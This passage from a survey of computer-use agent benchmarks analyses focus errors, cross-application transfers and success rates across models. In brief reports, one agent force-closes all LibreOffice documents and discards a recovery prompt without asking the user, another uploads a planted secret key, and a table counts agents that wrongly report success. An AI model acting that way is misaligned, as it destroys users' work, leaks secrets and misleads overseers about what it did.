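| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21% | 19.25% | 20.84% | 10.28% | 22.54% |
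| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 18.94% | 15.19% | 15.51% | 14.44% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20% | 13.85% | 13.61% | 13.09% | 13.97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99% | 5.79% | 8.32% | 1.86% | 7.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 2.76% | 2.78% | 5.20% | 4.61% |
| GPT-4o | 5.38% | 3.68% | 4.82% | 1.44% | 3.12% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24% | 3.68% | 4.24% | 0.86% | 1.98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23% | 1.97% | 2.25% | 1.41% | 2.54% |
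| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97% | 1.59% | 0.00% | 0.77% | 1.45% |

An overlapping window lowered every model's score. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed about a fifth fewer tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two thirds fewer, dropping from about 30 to 10. When the applications were minimised, UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed about a third fewer tasks, although it could have brought the window back with a click or two.

Of the four disturbances, pop-ups hurt performance most in six of the nine models, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which lost more than half its successes. The pop-ups can't receive input, so this drop comes from the image distracting the agent or hiding what it needs, not from keystrokes going to the wrong window. The other three disturbances change the real windows, but they also change what the agent sees, so we can't separate focus errors from distraction using the scores.

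In one run that Sun and colleagues examined closely, UI-TARS-1.5-7B interpreted the effect of Win+D as its own previous action having closed the window. In another, an accidental touch opened a menu while the model was creating a file, and the model used that menu to try to save the file, which didn't exist yet.

The agents had at most 15 steps per task. The paper's implementation notes give a limit of 10, but some of its experiments introduce a disturbance at step 12, which is possible only with the higher limit. Even with 15 steps, an agent that takes three to restore a window has used a fifth of them, so part of the drop may reflect a shortage of steps rather than an inability to recover.

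The models are also old, dating from 2024 and 2025. The best completed less than a quarter of the undisturbed tasks, whereas leading agents now complete most of OSWorld-Verified. The weakest models' scores are each based on about 15 completed tasks, too few to measure a drop precisely. AgentHijack shows that window disturbances can matter a great deal, but its percentages don't apply to current agents.

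### Interruptions from real windows

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more realistic test, OSWorld-Noisy, with 153 small scripts that interrupt an agent during an OSWorld task. Forty-five imitate another person working in a different program, for example taking notes or browsing folders. Another 99 produce notifications, dialogs and similar interruptions. The remaining nine cover, move or shrink the agent's own window, or show a network prompt.

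The scripts can take the focus, but they never type into windows they didn't open or change the files that the scoring script checks, so every task remains possible. The team kept 24 of the scripts for testing. Each of the 300 test tasks has one interruption, which is the same for every model.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 22.7% of the tasks without interruptions and 20.3% with them, a difference of about seven tasks. This drop is smaller than most of those in AgentHijack for the same model, but the two tests score success differently. OSWorld-Noisy counts a task as complete if at least one of eight attempts succeeds within 15 steps, which can hide a large drop in reliability. If an interruption halved the chance of success on each attempt from 40% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight would fall only from 98% to 83%.

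Although OSWorld-Noisy is a newer test, all its agents derive from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so it doesn't show how newer models perform. The team also reports a single score for all interruptions, which doesn't separate the effect of losing focus from that of a notification the agent could ignore.

### Making the agent name its window

The most direct remedy is for desktop typing commands to state their destination, as VisualWebArena's command already does. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* does this at the level of windows, with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. To click or type, the agent names the program and, if necessary, the window. The harness then tries to bring that window to the front. If it can't, it sends no input and reports a failure.

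The harness also accepts a focused dialog that belongs to the window the agent named. For example, if the agent names a word processor that has just opened a "Save as" dialog, moving the focus back to the main window would be a mistake. After a successful action, the harness waits 0.8 seconds and returns a new screenshot of the window so the agent can see what the action did.

These checks don't catch every error. If the agent leaves out the window's name, the harness sends the input without checking. A report of success means only that the input reached the right window, and the text may still have gone into the wrong field.

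The complete harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model. On multi-application tasks, the scores were 89.5% and 76.8%. But the harness also includes other changes, such as checking the computer before the task begins, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the window checks.

To measure what the checks contribute, the openJiuwen team removed some of them on 49 tasks in the word processor and the image editor. The agent completed all 49 tasks with every check in place and 47 with some removed. The team could not trace either failure to a missing check, and each setting was run only once, so a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

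The experiment was also a weak test of focus. Without the checks, the harness still raised the named window before each action, but it no longer waited for the window to become active or reported a failure if the window stayed inactive. The 49 tasks came from two single-application categories, where the agent has less reason to switch windows. Repeating the experiment on multi-application tasks would test focus better.

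*Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) uses a related method for replies that contain several actions. In one of its examples, the agent clicks a control, waits for a window named "Export", types "q3.csv", presses Enter and waits for the window to close. The agent sends these actions all at once, but the typing doesn't begin until the window appears. This keeps most of the speed of a batch and removes the risk that the filename goes to the previous window. The agent is also instructed to verify an application's window before sending it input.

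### Making dialogs visible

Takeshita's team tried to help the agent recognise dialogs with a program that compares the accessibility tree before and after each action. If more than 30% of the earlier controls are still in roughly the same place, after allowing for scrolling, the program treats the screen as the same and any new controls as a possible dialog. It adds points for menus, dialogs and buttons with names such as "OK" or "Cancel", and subtracts points for images and labels. On the first screen, where there is no earlier tree to compare, it searches for words such as "cookie" and "accept".

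This worked on the flight-booking task. The agent saw the dialog and tried to close it, then set the necessary switches, confirmed, and completed the booking.

Across 358 OSWorld tasks, however, dialog detection alone slightly lowered the success rate, from 15.6% with the unmodified tree to 13.4%. Takeshita and colleagues explain that the agent handled the dialogs but often failed later in the task. The full method, which also shortens the tree and groups its controls by region, raised the success rate to 20.7%. On tasks that used several applications, however, the rate stayed at 10.8% with the full method.

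### A second model that watches the run

AgentHijack's remedy is a second model, called the onlooker. Before the task starts, it checks for problems such as a locked screen or a missing network connection. During the run, it compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes a short description of what changed. If every window suddenly disappears, the description can help the agent recognize that its last click wasn't the cause.

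The team combined the onlooker with extra training, in which UI-TARS-1.5-7B practised on disturbed screens. The table compares this combination with the original model.

| Condition | Original model | With training and onlooker | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 24.21% | 27.80% | 3.59 |
| Overlapping windows | 19.25% | 21.17% | 1.92 |
| Minimised applications | 20.84% | 24.51% | 3.67 |
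| Pop-ups | 10.28% | 21.51% | 11.23 |
| Accidental touch | 22.54% | 24.37% | 1.83 |

The combination helped in every condition, and the agent gained 3.59 points when nothing disturbed it. With overlapping windows it gained only 1.92 points, so the drop caused by an overlapping window grew from 5.0 points to 6.6. The drop caused by minimised applications stayed at about 3.3 points. The agent became better at the tasks and at ignoring pop-ups, but hardly any better at coping with changes to its windows. The training also used 128 tasks from the benchmark, which may have inflated the gains.

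Training with interruptions had a similarly small effect in OSWorld-Noisy. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B on successful runs from a quiet desktop and another on runs that included interruptions. When tested with interruptions, the first completed 28.3% of the 300 tasks and the second 29.0%, a difference of two tasks. Both did much better than the original model, which completed 20.3%, but 86 of the test tasks were also training tasks, and these accounted for most of the gain in the copy trained with interruptions.

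### No direct count of focus errors

None of these studies counts how often an agent's keystrokes reach the wrong window. Lists of error types usually combine focus errors with others. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), for example, has a category for skipping a necessary earlier step, which includes both typing without first selecting the field and failing to close something that covers the target. Dong and colleagues' audit of 150 failed runs has no category for focus, so a keystroke sent to the wrong window could be classed as a grounding error, a wrongly used command or a repeated action that changed nothing.

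In Zhang and colleagues' study of failed OSWorld runs, mouse or keyboard slips other than wrong coordinates or elements caused only four of the 204 failures, about 2%, which gives a rough idea of how common focus errors are. The annotators may have counted some focus errors as wrong elements or misread screens, so the true share of focus errors could be higher. OSWorld also prepares the windows in advance and doesn't deliberately interrupt the agent, which probably makes focus errors rarer than on a busy desktop.

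Counting keystrokes sent to the wrong window from screenshots would be unreliable. WindowsWorld uses a vision model to check whether an agent has reached each intermediate goal, and Li and colleagues found that the model sometimes accepted an action that had only appeared to succeed, because a change of window hid the real state. The operating system tracks which window is active, so a harness could record the active window with every keystroke.

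## What goes wrong when work passes between applications

In a multi-application task, the number an agent has to type usually comes from another program and can get lost or changed on the way. The agent can then type the wrong number even if every keystroke goes to the right window.

### The steps of a transfer

Suppose an agent has to enter the total from an emailed hotel receipt in a spreadsheet, save the sheet as a PDF and upload the PDF to an expenses website. The agent must also find the total in the email, retain it while switching programs and check the result.

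The receipt is in a mail account, where the agent can open the wrong message or take the wrong figure from the right one. One receipt in OSWorld 2.0, for a stay in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99. An agent that stops at the first large amount takes $1,846.00, which is plausible but wrong.

The agent then has to keep the total while it moves to the spreadsheet. The clipboard normally holds one item, so copying the booking number replaces the total. The agent can also rely on its context, the text and images that the model receives at each step. On a long task, the harness may drop or summarise older steps to make room, which can lose the exact amount.

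*Pack Light, CarryOn* (Lu, McAuley and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three forms of progress. Some progress is in work products such as files, which the agent can reopen. Findings, such as the total on a receipt, may exist only in the agent's context, so the agent needs to record them with their source. Other progress, such as a half-completed form, exists only inside one application or session, and the agent has to go back there to use it.

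Each program keeps its own open document, selection and unsaved changes when the agent switches to another. If the switch fails, the agent can paste back into the source, as in the WindowsWorld run. Even when it succeeds, it can bring up the wrong document, such as last month's spreadsheet.

Once the agent enters the total, the number is part of an unsaved document. It may be in the wrong cell or have replaced a value that should have stayed. If the language settings use a comma as the decimal mark, the spreadsheet may also store "2,353.99" as text, and a sum over the column will then leave it out.

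Until the agent saves the spreadsheet, the new total exists only in the program's memory, and any other program that opens the file gets the old version. The PDF is a separate copy, so if the agent corrects the spreadsheet after exporting it, the PDF keeps the mistake. Exporting to CSV, a plain-text format for tables, keeps only one sheet and loses the formatting. Shen and colleagues point out that a document can look complete on screen while its exported file is wrong.

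The upload creates a record on the expenses website, but that record may still be a draft. A confirmation message shows that the site accepted the form, not that the amount is correct. To check the amount, the agent has to compare the submitted record and the attached PDF with the original receipt. If it compares them only with its own spreadsheet, it will miss a total that it misread at the start, because all three will contain the same error.

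### Two careless transfers

A run by GPT-5.5 shows how an agent can put unsaved work at risk. The agent had to make a spinning 3D logo and place it on a slide in LibreOffice. When LibreOffice became unstable, the agent force-closed it five times with a command that closes every LibreOffice document, not just the one in the task. When LibreOffice then offered to recover the presentation, the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed without asking the user. It received 75% of the credit for the task.

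An agent can also transfer more than it should. In another run described by XLANG Lab, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to upload a machine-learning project to GitLab, a site for hosting code. At step 56, it opened a program file in which the researchers had planted a secret key. It used the file to work out how the program ran, and by step 391 it had uploaded the file with the rest of the project. The agent got full marks for the task, and only a separate safety check detected the leak.

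### How this differs from work across several websites

Many of these problems can also occur in a browser, where an agent that moves between websites has to remember facts and reconcile sources that disagree. Dong and colleagues observe that in longer tasks across several sites, early searches and navigation choices affect much later actions. A website's records can also change during the task, because they depend on the login session, background updates and other services.

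CarryOn offers a way to test whether memory is a problem in both settings. It replaces the agent's history with short records of what the agent has produced or found, a list of unfinished work and constraints, and the most recent steps in full. With Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 from 43.9% to 49.7%. On 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research across many documents, it raised accuracy from 49% to 56%.

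Neither gain is conclusive. XLANG Lab had earlier measured a partial score of 49.1% for Opus 4.7 without CarryOn, so two runs of the same model can differ by almost as much as the gain in partial score. The other gain, seven questions out of 100, could also be due to chance.

Forgetting earlier steps has a larger effect. On 40 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Lu and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent steps lowered the partial score from 50.3% to 37.4%. An ordinary summary of the history lowered it to 44.9%, while the memory method CarryOn raised it to 55.9%. CarryOn and the unmodified agent each fully completed nine tasks, so CarryOn's higher score came from partial credit.

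The desktop adds other places where information can be, and other ways to damage it:

| Step | Across several websites | What the desktop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Pages, messages and account records | Local files and documents open in other programs |
| Hold | Context, clipboard and open tabs | Intermediate files that the agent makes itself |
| Switch | Tabs, each with a DOM | Windows without a common structure, some with unsaved changes |
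| Place | Form fields and editors within a page | Cells, slides, image layers and video timelines |
| Save | The site usually stores the submitted form | The agent often chooses the name, folder and format |
| Check | Reload the page and read the record | Reopen the saved file, sometimes in another program |

The lack of a shared page structure matters most for harnesses that rely on the DOM, because parts of desktop applications, such as a video editor's timeline, have no DOM. Dong and colleagues add that later steps on a desktop may depend on changes that are no longer visible. If an agent shrinks a picture in an image editor and then inserts it in a report, the report doesn't show that the picture was once larger.

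The division isn't strict, because websites can have drafts, downloads and uploads, and some desktop programs save automatically. An agent that never leaves the browser may therefore face some of the problems in the right-hand column, but a benchmark of searches and short forms will rarely test them.

### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test longer, more connected work than the original OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. The median is approximate because two annotators gave each task a time range, such as two to five hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints.

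The tasks involve an average of 2.44 applications or services, compared with 1.35 in OSWorld. The count includes programs that agents chose to open but didn't need, such as a code editor for writing scripts. Judging by the instructions and starting setup alone, 64.8% of the tasks need at least two applications or services.

About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. They gave each task a set of emails, bank records, earlier forms and messages in which names, dates and amounts agree unless the task calls for a conflict. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent can question a simulated user, which is a language model given only certain facts about the task.

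The benchmark includes 31 websites that the researchers host themselves. MailHub stands in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and VaultBank for an online bank. Most of the sites have invented names so that an agent doesn't continue on the real site by mistake after closing a tab.

Each of these websites counts as a separate service, so a task that moves from MailHub to VaultBank counts as using two services even if the agent never leaves the browser. Chrome is needed in 62 of the 108 tasks, while LibreOffice's word processor, the most common desktop program, is needed in 13. The average of 2.44 therefore mixes work across websites with work across desktop programs, and a low score on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't necessarily mean the agent has trouble with files or windows.

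### A reimbursement claim

In Task 008, the user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. According to the instruction, the receipts are in MailHub, the charges are in VaultBank and the claim is to be filed on a website called ExpenseFlow. A document with the reimbursement rules is already open in the word processor.

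XLANG Lab prints a run of 493 steps that used five applications:

| Step | What the agent did | Why it mattered later |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Read the rules in the word processor | They give an account code for each type of expense |
| 97 and 102 | Opened two accommodation receipts in MailHub | They give the places, dates and totals |
| 139 | Opened an earlier claim in ExpenseFlow | It has the employee number and cost centre |
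| 249 | Filtered the VaultBank charges by travel | The amounts have to match the receipts |
| 274 | Ran a script that made three documents | The claim needs them as attachments |
| 290 | Began filling in the new claim | The form combines information from the earlier steps |
| 492 | Submitted the claim | The final check should have come before this |

The task requires more than copying because neither the instruction nor any of the emails includes the employee number. The user only suggests looking at a previous claim for personal details, so the agent has to recognise that the number is missing and find it there. The agent did this correctly.

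The agent had to retain the account codes from step 9, when it read them, until at least step 290, when it began the form. In between, it went through receipts, bank charges and an old claim, all of which contained other numbers.

The agent submitted a claim with five expense lines, an approver and three attachments, and received a partial score of 0.76. It had entered the wrong location for a per diem (a fixed daily allowance), and some images were missing from the attachments. The agent had read both accommodation receipts by step 102, so it probably lost or confused the location between reading them and filling in the form. The script probably left out the images when it made the documents at step 274. The agent could have found both errors by comparing the finished claim with its sources before submitting.

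XLANG Lab doesn't say which model produced this run. It describes the same two weaknesses in Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at the task, where details of the per diem and attachments changed by mistake before submission.

### A purchase order that changes

In Task 035, the agent helps an accountant complete a purchase order form, a workbook on the desktop. The workbook already contains each team's requests. The manager has posted the budget limits, permitted suppliers and exceptions in a TeamChat channel, and private messages contain further details.

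The rules change while the agent is working. A notification from the finance channel appears as the agent reads one colleague's request. Later, a message reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. Another message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved supplier.

After this last message, the agent has to recheck rows it has already dealt with. A $1,500 item that broke the old limit may now be acceptable, and an approved order from the old supplier may no longer be. An agent that applies the message only to the remaining requests would miss these changes.

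Three agents made errors at different points. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure intact but failed to find a late approval relating to Salesforce. GPT-5.5 went wrong when entering its results. It edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

MiniMax M3 made both kinds of mistake. It found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it missed the late approval, changed the protected row, and included rejected purchases in its record. Reminding agents to watch the chat would fix only some of these failures, because an agent given every message in its instructions could still have made GPT-5.5's mistake.

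### How strong is the evidence on hidden state?

XLANG Lab argues that agents struggle most with hidden state, which is information that the instruction doesn't provide and the agent has to recover or keep up to date. The researchers reviewed runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and recorded whether the agent handled each difficulty in a task, failed because of it, or never faced it.

This review separates the causes of failure better than the scores do, because an agent can fail a task before reaching the difficult part. But the scores give little support to the claim that agents do worst with hidden state. The table shows partial scores for several overlapping groups of tasks.

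| What the task requires | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring information that nobody has stated | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Responding to changes during the task | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Combining several sources | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
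| All tasks | 108 | 49.1% | 49.5% |

The lab calls the first four groups hidden-state problems. Both models score close to their overall averages on these groups, and lower on tasks with a tutorial. Each model fully completed three of the ten tasks that change along the way, about twice its usual rate, but ten tasks are too few for a reliable comparison.

Agents can also combine sources successfully. In one task, GPT-5.5 took a schedule of project defences from email attachments, compared it with the user's calendar, added the required events and removed only the personal events that conflicted with them. The evidence suggests only that agents often lose exact details when they must keep many of them consistent until the end.

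### Lost constraints and skipped checks

XLANG Lab also used GPT-5.5 to label behaviour in 108 runs by each of four models, based on structured reports of the runs. A run could have several labels, and people then verified them. GPT-5.5 was one of the four models, so some of the runs it labelled were its own.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the goal or lost constraints | 58 | 52 | 45 | 88 |
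| Left a plausible but inexact result | 91 | 92 | 97 | 103 |
| Stopped too early or wrongly reported success | 86 | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 26 | 1 | 13 | 34 |
| Possible fault in the scoring or environment | 43 | 46 | 46 | 33 |

Most agents stopped while they still had time to check their work. GPT-5.5 ran short of steps or time in only one run but stopped too early or wrongly reported success in 90, so more steps alone would do little to help it. Opus 4.7 ran short in 26 runs, so more steps or time might help it more.

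Some agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. One task was to apply for a student visa document. The applicant needed $18,000, but the bank certificate showed only $12,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the gap, asked for a new certificate and checked it before submitting. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application. Only six tasks test whether an agent asks the user, which is too few to show how often agents guess instead.

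The labels in the last row of the table suggest that the scoring script or the environment may have contributed to the failure in roughly a third to two fifths of the runs, so the agent may have done more of the work correctly than its score indicates.

The researchers calculated the figure of less than 7% for recovery and repair by dividing runs into five-step windows and classifying what the agent was doing in each. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% of its windows on recovery and about 3% on repair. Across the models, checking took up 9.8% of windows and carrying out actions took up 10.1%. But XLANG Lab found that the agents often failed to check what mattered for the task, or noticed a problem and didn't change their plan.

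The 7% figure doesn't show how much repair the agents needed, because an agent that fixes an error in one step spends less time on repair than one that keeps trying the wrong fix. Also, 98 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs were labelled as containing repeated retries or attempts to recover, which complicates the lab's view that agents neglect their mistakes. Agents may need better ways to diagnose errors more than extra time to repair them.

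### What newer models have changed

These counts cover models from the first half of 2026 and leave out Claude Opus 4.8 and everything released since. Full completion has risen from 20.6% to as much as 44.3%, which is Claude Opus 5's score on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. However, Steel.dev warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark have different tasks and grading.

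OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles changing instructions better. Earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and dropped the original request or its constraints. Astra is meant to add the new requirement and continue the wider task. It also asks questions when the answer could change the result.

In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search earlier parts of the session. This should make Astra less likely to lose an exact figure in a summary. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't separately report its effect on desktop work.

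These changes address only part of the purchase order problem. When a user sends Astra a new instruction, the message goes straight to the model. In Task 035, the correction appears in a chat program, and the agent has to notice the notification, open the channel and recognise that the message affects its work. An agent that follows new instructions well can still miss one it has to find for itself.

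The newer models still have trouble with long tasks. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and others. They concluded that agents often fail when they have to keep track of changing information and produce correct, lasting results, although the leading models did better than people on Linux.

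## Does success fall as tasks use more applications?

On most benchmarks, agents complete a smaller share of tasks as the number of applications grows. Each transfer between applications is another chance to lose a figure or damage a file, which may explain part of this. But tasks that use more applications are usually longer too, and long tasks are hard even inside a single application.

### WindowsWorld

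Li and colleagues published WindowsWorld in April 2026 to test office work that uses several programs. It has 181 tasks on 17 Windows applications, and 77.9% of the tasks need at least two applications. Excel, Thunderbird and Chrome each appear in 70 or more tasks. A language model wrote the tasks around 16 occupations, such as accountant and software engineer. Automatic filters then removed near-duplicates and dead links, and four annotators rejected tasks with ambiguous instructions.

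The benchmark has four levels:

- Level 1 tasks stay in one application, for example formatting a settings file in VS Code.
- Level 2 tasks pass through two or three applications in a fixed order, such as cropping a logo in Paint and emailing it from Thunderbird.
- Level 3 tasks add decisions, calculations or more applications. In one, the agent researches three programs on GitHub and summarises them in a Word document.
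- Level 4 tasks are impossible, usually because a file or web address doesn't exist.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed. Agent S3 and UiPath are harnesses built around a model. The percentages imply 39, 80, 50 and 12 tasks on the four levels.

| Agent | Input | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 35.9% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 20.4% |
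| Gemini 3 Flash | Screenshot | 38.5% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Agent S3 with Gemini 3 Flash | Screenshot | 30.8% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 41.9% | 9.7% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 7.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| UiPath with Gemini 3 Flash | Screenshot | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 4.6% |
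| GPT-5.2 | Screenshot | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Screenshot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues say that every agent stayed below 21% on multi-application tasks, but they base this on a 20.4% average over all four levels, including the single-application tasks. On levels 2 and 3 together, the best agent completed 21 of 130 tasks, or 16%.

The bottom rows show little about the effect of extra applications because those agents failed almost every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the level 1 tasks within 15 steps, but Yutori reports that it completed 42.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with the same limit. Something about the setup probably made it fail regardless of the number of applications. The models are also several generations old.

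The Gemini models' scores fall by at least half from level 1 to level 2. Li and colleagues' chart also shows success dropping steeply as the number of applications increases.

But many failures came too early to be caused by a transfer between applications. On level 2 and 3 tasks, when given only screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro missed the first checkpoint in 39.2% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 23.1%. In the logo task, the first checkpoint only requires the picture to be open. Some agents had trouble opening files with Chinese names, a keyboard problem that can also occur in a single program.

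The levels don't separate tasks cleanly by number of applications either. One level 1 task has the agent look up a page in Chrome and copy a paragraph into Notepad. Level 3 tasks differ from level 2 tasks in the reasoning they require as well as in the number of applications.

### How much of the fall is length?

Li and colleagues estimated that an expert would need an average minimum of 9.67 actions for level 1 tasks, 18.13 for level 2 and 27.81 for level 3, so the multi-application tasks are two to three times as long.

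Longer tasks can lower success even if the agent is just as accurate on each action. As in the earlier calculation, an agent that gets each action right with probability p, and doesn't correct its mistakes, completes n actions with probability pⁿ. Gemini 3 Flash completed 38.5% of the level 1 tasks using screenshots alone, which gives p = 0.906. At the same p, the expected success rate is 17% for tasks of 18.13 actions and 6% for tasks of 27.81. The table repeats this calculation for the four strongest entries.

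| Agent | Level 2, from length alone | Level 2, actual | Level 3, from length alone | Level 3, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, screenshot and tree | 15% | 17.5% | 5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, screenshot | 17% | 15.0% | 6% | 8.0% |
| Agent S3 with Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 16.3% | 3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, screenshot and tree | 20% | 9.7% | 8% | 6.5% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro did clearly worse than its length-based estimate, and only on level 2. The other three entries did about as well as the formula predicts, or better. The formula is crude, since it uses average lengths and assumes every action is equally likely to fail. Still, the scores by level would look much the same if switching programs added no difficulty.

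The step limits may also have lowered the scores. Agents had 15, 25 and 40 steps on the first three levels, or 1.55, 1.38 and 1.44 times the minimum number of actions. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that even leading agents of the time took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. At that rate, an agent would run out of steps on all three levels unless it combined several actions into one step.

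### A comparison at equal length

To control for task length, Li and colleagues compared single-application (level 1) and multi-application (level 2) tasks that averaged 10.92 and 11.26 actions. Agents completed 46.15% of the single-application tasks and 14.29% of the multi-application ones. They passed 65.74% and 35.14% of the intermediate checkpoints, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that switching context and keeping track of several applications are the main bottlenecks, more than the number of steps.

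This is the most direct evidence that using more applications in itself lowers success. A shortage of steps can't explain the gap, because level 2 tasks of this length had a limit of 25 steps and level 1 tasks only 15.

However, Li and colleagues don't name the model or give the number of tasks. If the figures come from one run of one model, 46.15% means 6 of 13 tasks or 12 of 26, and 14.29% means one success in every seven tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance if the results were 6 of 13 and 1 of 7, but chance would be a much less likely explanation if they were 12 of 26 and 5 of 35.

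Tasks of equal length can still differ in other ways. Formatting a file in VS Code takes one menu command and a save, while emailing a cropped picture requires an image tool, a file dialog, an address and a subject line, and the agent could be bad at any of them. To attribute lower success to switching between programs, one would need to know how well the agent does each part separately.

### OSWorld's multi-application group

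Stronger agents have been tested on OSWorld, which has 93 multi-application tasks when evaluators leave out the Google Drive ones. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reports scores by application for two leaderboard entries and its own openJiuwen harness. *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does the same for an Alibaba agent that uses only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Subtracting the multi-application tasks from the totals gives the score on the other tasks.

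| System | Multi-application tasks | All other tasks | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| openJiuwen with Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 95.0% | 2.1 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 84.7% | 92.1% | 1.9 |
| Qwen-CUA | 77.9% | 89.0% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's own agent | 76.8% | 85.7% | 1.6 |

All four systems did worse on the multi-application tasks, by 5.5 to 11.1 points. The best system had the smallest drop, but it also fails on few tasks overall. The four look similar when compared by failure rate, since each failed 1.6 to 2.1 times as often when a task used several applications.

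Strong agents don't always do worst on tasks that use several applications. openJiuwen scored 80.3% on tasks in Chrome alone and Intelligence-Indeed scored 78.1%, both well below their multi-application scores. Claude Opus 5 did worst on tasks in the mail program, with 73.3%, though there were only 15 of these tasks.

None of these comparisons adjusts for task length. Abhyankar and colleagues recorded the minimum steps for every task in the original OSWorld, so anyone with the results for individual tasks should be able to compare multi-application tasks with single-application tasks that need as many steps.

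### Tasks with at least four applications

If extra applications were a serious obstacle in themselves, agents should struggle most when a task needs four or more. OSWorld-Pro, the benchmark with step-by-step labels, has 109 such tasks. Another 117 involve applications that other benchmarks rarely use, such as an archive manager or LibreOffice Draw. Wang and colleagues report these completion rates:

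| Model | Unusual applications | Four or more applications | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 83.5% | +4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.6% | 80.7% | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 74.3% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.1% | 81.7% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.4% | 71.6% | −2.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.2% | 43.1% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.1% | 70.6% | −5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.8% | 59.6% | −6.2 |
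| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 66.7% | 58.7% | −8.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43.6% | 33.9% | −9.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.2% | 30.3% | −9.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2% | 70.6% | −10.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20.5% | 6.4% | −14.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 32.5% | 11.0% | −21.5 |

The six open-weight models scored an average of 11 points lower on tasks with four or more applications. The eight closed models dropped by an average of 2.3 points, and four of them had little or no drop. With groups of this size, the difference for a model near 80% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so Opus 4.8's higher score on these tasks may be chance. Opus 5's drop is nearly twice the standard error, so it is less likely to be chance. Opus 5 completed 77 of the same 109 tasks, while the older Opus 4.8 completed 91.

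Wang and colleagues' results show that a strong agent can still succeed on tasks that use four applications, but they aren't a clean test of the number of applications. The other group of tasks is also made harder by unfamiliar programs, which may hide part of any drop in success from using several applications. That group isn't limited to single-application tasks either, since the benchmark averages 3.45 applications per task. The scoring may also raise success rates on tasks with many handovers, because a subgoal counts as complete if the agent achieved it at any point, even if later work undid it.

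All six open-weight models scored lower on unfamiliar versions of Linux than on tasks with four or more applications. Kimi K3, for example, completed 24.1% of the tasks on unfamiliar versions and 43.1% of those with four or more applications.

### Long tasks fail inside one application too

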